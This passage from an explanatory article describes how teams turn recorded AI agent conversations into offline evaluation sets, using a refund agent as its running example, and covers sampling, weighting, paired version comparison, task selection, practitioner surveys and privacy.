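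| Claude Code's faults | Live sessions | Users' reports | Users' own sessions | Whole sessions | Users and engineers | What goes wrong that nobody tested for? |
| Fable 5's suspension | Developers' own work | Developers who used the model early | Developers' own projects | Whole job, with a developer | Merged within seven days | Did access to the model change how much work developers merged? |
| AgentRewardBench | Finished runs by web agents | Runs on five benchmarks | None needed | None | Experts check the judge | How far can a team trust a judge's verdict? |

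Deployment Simulation is the only method of replaying recorded work that draws at random from all eligible traffic, so it is the only one whose failure rates can serve as forecasts. The methods that restore a whole job lose the most material, and each filter that makes tasks easier to restore or grade can also make the set less like what users ask for. A team therefore has to decide what question the evaluation should answer before selecting tasks.

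### Which questions each method can answer

In offline tests, the lamp shop can run an unreleased version of its agent and the current one on the same tasks, repeat them, and check the results against known answers. It can also simulate risky situations, such as a customer trying to get a refund on a stranger's order. Only monitoring shows the actual mix of requests and how it changes, problems nobody anticipated, and whether customers had to complain again.

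Some claims need both kinds of evidence:

| Claim | From offline tests | From live use |
|---|---|---|
| The new version will fail fewer customers | Both versions' pass rates on each kind of request | How common each kind of request is |
| A dangerous failure is rare | How often the agent fails when testers stage the situation | How often the situation arises |
| A repair worked | The failure no longer occurs in repeated trials | Customers stop running into it |
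| The offline score predicts live performance | A forecast made before release | The rate observed afterwards |

An A/B test can support the first claim directly, but only after some customers have used the new version. Anthropic notes that the test can take days or weeks to reach a clear result, which may not explain why the numbers changed. Offline tests can rule out the worst versions first, leaving fewer to try on customers.

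### From traces to tasks

Anthropic recommends starting an evaluation set with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough for a small set to detect. A team that hasn't launched its agent has no traces yet, but it can base tasks on the checks its developers already run by hand. Once the agent is live, the team can add tasks from its bug tracker and support queue.

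Suppose the refund agent has handled 20,000 conversations, and the shop's monitor has flagged 2% of them as failures because of low ratings, repeat complaints or a judge's verdict. The shop should draw one random sample from the flagged traces and another from the rest. The second sample matters because a polite message about a refund that never happened may not trigger a flag.

Somebody who knows the refund policy then reads the traces and writes a sentence about what went wrong in each failure. Similar failures are grouped into named types, such as "refunded the wrong one of two orders" or "promised a refund without issuing it". A name like "poor reasoning" is less useful, because a developer can't tell from it what to change and a grader can't tell what to check.

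Many traces will be nearly identical. Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* describes a service that removes near copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap by comparing short fingerprints of them. The service also drops messages too short to test anything. It returns 15 to 1,000 rows, or fewer than requested if it finds too few distinct traces.

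Similar wording doesn't always mean the same task, though. Two customers can both write "my lamp is broken, I want a refund", one after three days and the other after 45, and the agent should refund only the first. The shop should treat two traces as duplicates only if the facts that decide the correct action also match. It should keep a count of the duplicates it removes, because removing them may turn a request that makes up a tenth of all traffic into one task in a hundred.

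Before turning a trace into a task, the shop replaces names, addresses and card details. Each detail needs the same replacement everywhere it appears. If the customer becomes "Anna Berg" in the conversation but keeps her real name in the order database, the lookup will fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the agent.

The next step is to restore the starting state. The shop can't use the live database, because order 4471 already has a refund on it. If the shop keeps daily backups, it can copy the relevant records from before the conversation. Otherwise it can rebuild them from the results of the original lookups, but it also has to add the orders the agent never opened, because a database with only one order can't test whether the agent picks the right one. The task's clock also has to be set to the original date, or a customer who wrote after three days will appear to have missed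 the 30-day limit.

Microsoft's service doesn't do this part. Each row of its datasets contains a description, the user's query and the agent's response, which is enough to test a single answer but not a multi-step task such as a refund. The recorded response also can't serve as an answer key, because it comes from the old agent and may be the mistake the shop wants to fix.

Microsoft recommends collecting traces from one version of the agent at a time, because traces from mixed versions can include behavior that has since disappeared. It suggests a seven-day window for a general set and a narrow window around a known incident for regression tests. For the shop, traces from a week in January might mostly concern returned Christmas presents, so several separate weeks would be safer.

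### Criteria, graders and upkeep

For each task, someone writes down the required outcome and the few things the agent must not do. The criteria should be finished before anyone sees how the new version behaves, because it is tempting to excuse a mistake that sounds reasonable. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality being graded, such as clarity or tone.

The set also needs tasks in which the agent should refuse or do nothing. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Claude had to search for the weather but answer from memory when asked who founded Apple, and a test with only questions like the weather one would have rewarded searching for everything. If all 50 of the shop's tasks called for a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would score 100%. Replacing 20 of them with tasks that don't call for a refund would lower its score to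 60%. The new tasks could include a customer who writes after 45 days, one who already has her refund, and one who only asks how long refunds take.

The shop then tests the graders on a correct run, an empty run and a few runs with plausible mistakes. It also checks that the agent under test has the same instructions and tools as the live agent.

Developers will read the failed runs and adjust the agent until it passes, so some tasks should be hidden from them. Out of 120 tasks, the shop might set aside 40 and run them only before a release. If the score on the other 80 rises from 70% to 90% while the score on the hidden 40 stays at 70%, the developers have probably fitted the agent to the tasks they could see. Tasks made from similar conversations should go into the same group, or the hidden tasks will resemble ones the developers have already seen. Whenever developers read failed runs from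 the hidden set, they learn what some of its tasks are, so the shop has to replace those tasks from time to time.

With every score, the shop should record the versions of the model, instructions, tools, policy, tasks and graders, including the model that acts as judge. If it changes anything other than the agent, it must rerun the old agent before comparing scores.

The shop should correct or retire tasks that a policy change has made wrong, and move tasks that every version of the agent passes into the regression tests. A set that has become too easy can hide progress. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work. Fresh traces are the natural source of replacement tasks, and Shi and colleagues designed Trace2Eval to take in new traces periodically.

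Somebody has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the shared testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. In the shop, the people who handle disputed refunds probably know better than the developers what a correct decision looks like.

### Weighting the score to traffic

Suppose 60 flagged and 60 unflagged traces become tasks, and the new version passes 30 of the flagged tasks and 54 of the unflagged ones.

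| Group | Traces | Share of traffic | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 2% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Unflagged | 19,600 | 98% | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The raw score is 84 out of 120, or 70%. But flagged conversations make up half of the tasks and only a fiftieth of the traffic. To estimate how the new version would do on the shop's actual mix, each group's pass rate has to count in proportion to its share of traffic:

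$$0.02 \times 50\% + 0.98 \times 90\% = 1.0\% + 88.2\% = 89.2\%$$

The weighted figure is the better one for questions about customers, such as how many refunds staff will have to correct next month. It is still rough, because with 60 unflagged tasks the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. It also changes little when known failures are fixed. If the new version passed all 60 flagged tasks, the weighted score would rise by only one point, to 90.2%.

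A developer trying to fix those failures should look at the 50%. The raw 70% is useful for tracking progress on a fixed set, but it depends on how many flagged and unflagged tasks the shop included. With 100 flagged tasks, 20 unflagged ones and the same pass rates, the raw score would be about 57%. Reporting the two pass rates separately avoids the confusion.

The weighting works even if the monitor's flags are inaccurate, as long as the sample from each group is random. Any failures the monitor missed are in the unflagged group, and a random sample of that group includes its share of them. If the shop drops the conversations that are hardest to restore, or picks varied ones as Microsoft's service does, the weights for the flagged and unflagged groups can't correct the resulting bias.

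The monitor flagged 2% of the old version's conversations, but the remaining 98% can't be compared with the new version's offline score of 89.2%. The monitor counts only the failures it detects, while the offline graders check every refund against a written answer, so they may catch failures that the monitor would miss. To find out whether the new version is worse, the shop has to run the old version on the same tasks.

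### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose it does so, with these results:

| Group | Both pass | Only old passes | Only new passes | Both fail | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Unflagged | 53 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 57 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

The raw score has risen from 57.5% to 70%, but the weighted score has fallen from 93.5% to 89.2%. A team that looked at only one of these scores would release or reject the new version depending on which score it chose.

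Comparing the versions task by task shows how much evidence there is for each change. The versions got different results on 22 of the flagged tasks, and the new version won 20 of them. If both versions were equally likely to win each of those 22 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times. The new version is clearly better at the known failures, but part of its advantage arises because the shop chose the flagged tasks from conversations in which the old version had apparently failed.

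Among the unflagged tasks, only five came out differently, four of them in favor of the old version. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time, so the fall in the weighted score could easily be due to chance. If b tasks are passed only by the old version and c only by the new one, out of n, the gap in pass rates and its standard error are:

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

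For the unflagged tasks, d is −5 points, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Treating the two sets of results as coming from different tasks would raise the standard error to 4.8 points, because differences in task difficulty would then add to the noise.

The individual tasks are also more informative than either total. The shop can read the runs for the four tasks that the old version passed and the new one failed. If all four involve customers with two orders, the new version probably has a specific fault that a developer can fix. If they have nothing in common, the shop can run each task several more times to see whether the failures persist.

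The shop would need about 260 unflagged tasks to detect a real five-point fall reliably, assuming the versions continue to differ on about 8% of them. More flagged tasks would hardly help detect such a fall, although they would help developers working on the known failures.

### Choosing a smaller set

A small team may not be able to afford to run hundreds of tasks after every edit. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) proposes a way to choose a few coding tasks that are useful even when each is run only once. The method starts from published results for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. The results cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each of which generally attempted every task four times.

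For each task, DeltaSelect picks one of the four runs at random for every combination and calculates the correlation between these single results and the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. DeltaSelect repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the task by the value that 95% of the correlations exceed, so a task ranks highly only if a single run per combination is nearly always informative. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a value of at least 0.50.

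DeltaSelect then goes down the ranking and takes every task that still fits the budget. It records the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes, rather than a single pass or fail. It converts these fractions to a common scale and gives more weight to tasks whose results better predicted the full score.

As a check, Conn calculated that nine tasks would be enough to tell apart two models whose full scores differ by 20.3 points. Running those tasks on both models would cost $113, compared with $3,064 for the full set of runs. Conn projected this from existing results and used the same data to choose the tasks and to test them. Running nearly all the tasks once would cost $741, so dropping the repeats cuts the cost about fourfold, and using fewer tasks cuts it a further 6.5-fold. Conn hasn't compared the method with picking tasks at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking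 contributes.

Conn also used eight of the tasks to revise a set of instructions for a coding agent. Over 13 evaluations, which cost $27.86, the cost of running the eight tasks fell from $4.18 to $1.75. The cost fell on every task, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, a gain that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33). Without the custom instructions, the same model at the next higher level of reasoning effort scored 45.5% for $1.34. Conn argues that instructions are still useful for controlling how an agent works, but a team that only wanted a better score at a lower cost could have dropped them and raised the reasoning effort.

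Published results predicted the model's baseline poorly. At the lowest effort, they implied a score of about −0.5% on these tasks (the conversion can produce values below zero), but the model scored 20.4% in the harness Conn used. A team has to measure its own baseline before it relies on a small set.

The shop couldn't apply DeltaSelect directly, because it doesn't have 50 versions of its agent with repeated runs. It could do something similar by running its tasks several times with a few versions and using the most consistent tasks for everyday checks. But it should keep the rest, because a task that every version passes has a correlation of zero and would rank near the bottom, even if it checks that the agent doesn't reveal another customer's address. Adjusting an agent to the same eight tasks 13 times also risks fitting it to those tasks, so the hidden tasks become more important as the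 everyday set gets smaller.

### How teams work in practice

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey suggests that more teams record what their agents do than test them. It drew 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. About 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents, while 52.4% ran offline evaluations and 37.3% evaluated live runs. Even among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells software for this work, and 63% of the respondents were in the technology industry, so the figures may not hold for other companies.

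In a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI, mostly founders and engineers, the most common method of evaluation was "vibe review", meaning that somebody looks at the output and decides whether it seems right (Yaron, 2026, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*). Among those building with agents, 89% let the agents change data, up from 52% in the previous year's survey. Evaluation was the problem respondents named most often, but it was only a few points ahead of others such as security, according to *the 2026 ai engineering report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), a written account of the same survey.

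Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams in 2025 and found that 15 had no set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the five that had built a set, four started from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The finding that 74% of production agents depend on human evaluation comes from a separate survey question with 31 answers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, and the human ones included experts approving an agent's suggestions during normal work, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of teams have people grade prepared tests.

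Few companies seem to employ people specifically to test agents. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 practitioners around the end of 2025, and 19 of them (70.4%) said that developers did the testing as a side task. Only six (22.2%) fed results from A/B tests back into development. With so few respondents, these percentages are rough.

Testing before release doesn't prevent every failure. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 readers and panel members in August 2026. Among those whose organizations test before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed and then failed a customer in the previous 12 months. A single failure in a year of frequent releases counts, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the tests are. Teams appear to be getting more cautious. Among organizations that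 deploy agents, the share that expected to keep human approval of production changes for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Both samples were self-selected and contained different people, so part of that rise may reflect who answered.

### Consent and privacy

Traces often contain more than the user typed. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. When the shop's agent looks up an order, the result may include an address and earlier purchases. The photo of the lamp may also show the customer's living room.

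One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed works with medical records and has a contract that bars its model provider from training on those records. That contract doesn't settle whether the company may copy a record into a test set. Each trial may send the record to the model under test, a second model that simulates the user and a third that grades the result, possibly run by three different companies. The company has to check that its customers' permission and its contracts cover all of these uses and allow employees to read the traces.

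A team should remove personal details from sessions before anyone reads them. Min and colleagues analyzed and annotated only sessions that had already been stripped of identifying information. Microsoft's service handles personal data automatically, but a person should still check the finished tasks, because a story about a wedding present broken on a certain date can identify someone without naming them.

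Removing too much information can spoil a task. If the software replaces every date with a blank, nobody can tell whether the customer met the 30-day limit. Moving all the dates in a task by the same number of days protects the customer better and keeps the intervals between them. If that isn't safe enough, the shop can write a new conversation with an invented customer and the same decision to make. The new version loses the original wording, along with the typing errors and missing details that may have confused the agent.

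Consent also affects who is in the sample. Suppose 40% of customers let the shop reuse their conversations, and the agent succeeds with 92% of them but with only 80% of everyone else. A test set built from the first group would give a success rate of 92%, while the true rate across all customers is 84.8%. Weighting can't correct this, because the set contains nobody from the second group. If its privacy terms allow, the shop can at least compare the two groups' ratings, refund amounts and repeat complaints without reading any messages. A large difference would suggest that the test results apply only to customers who agreed to share their conversations.
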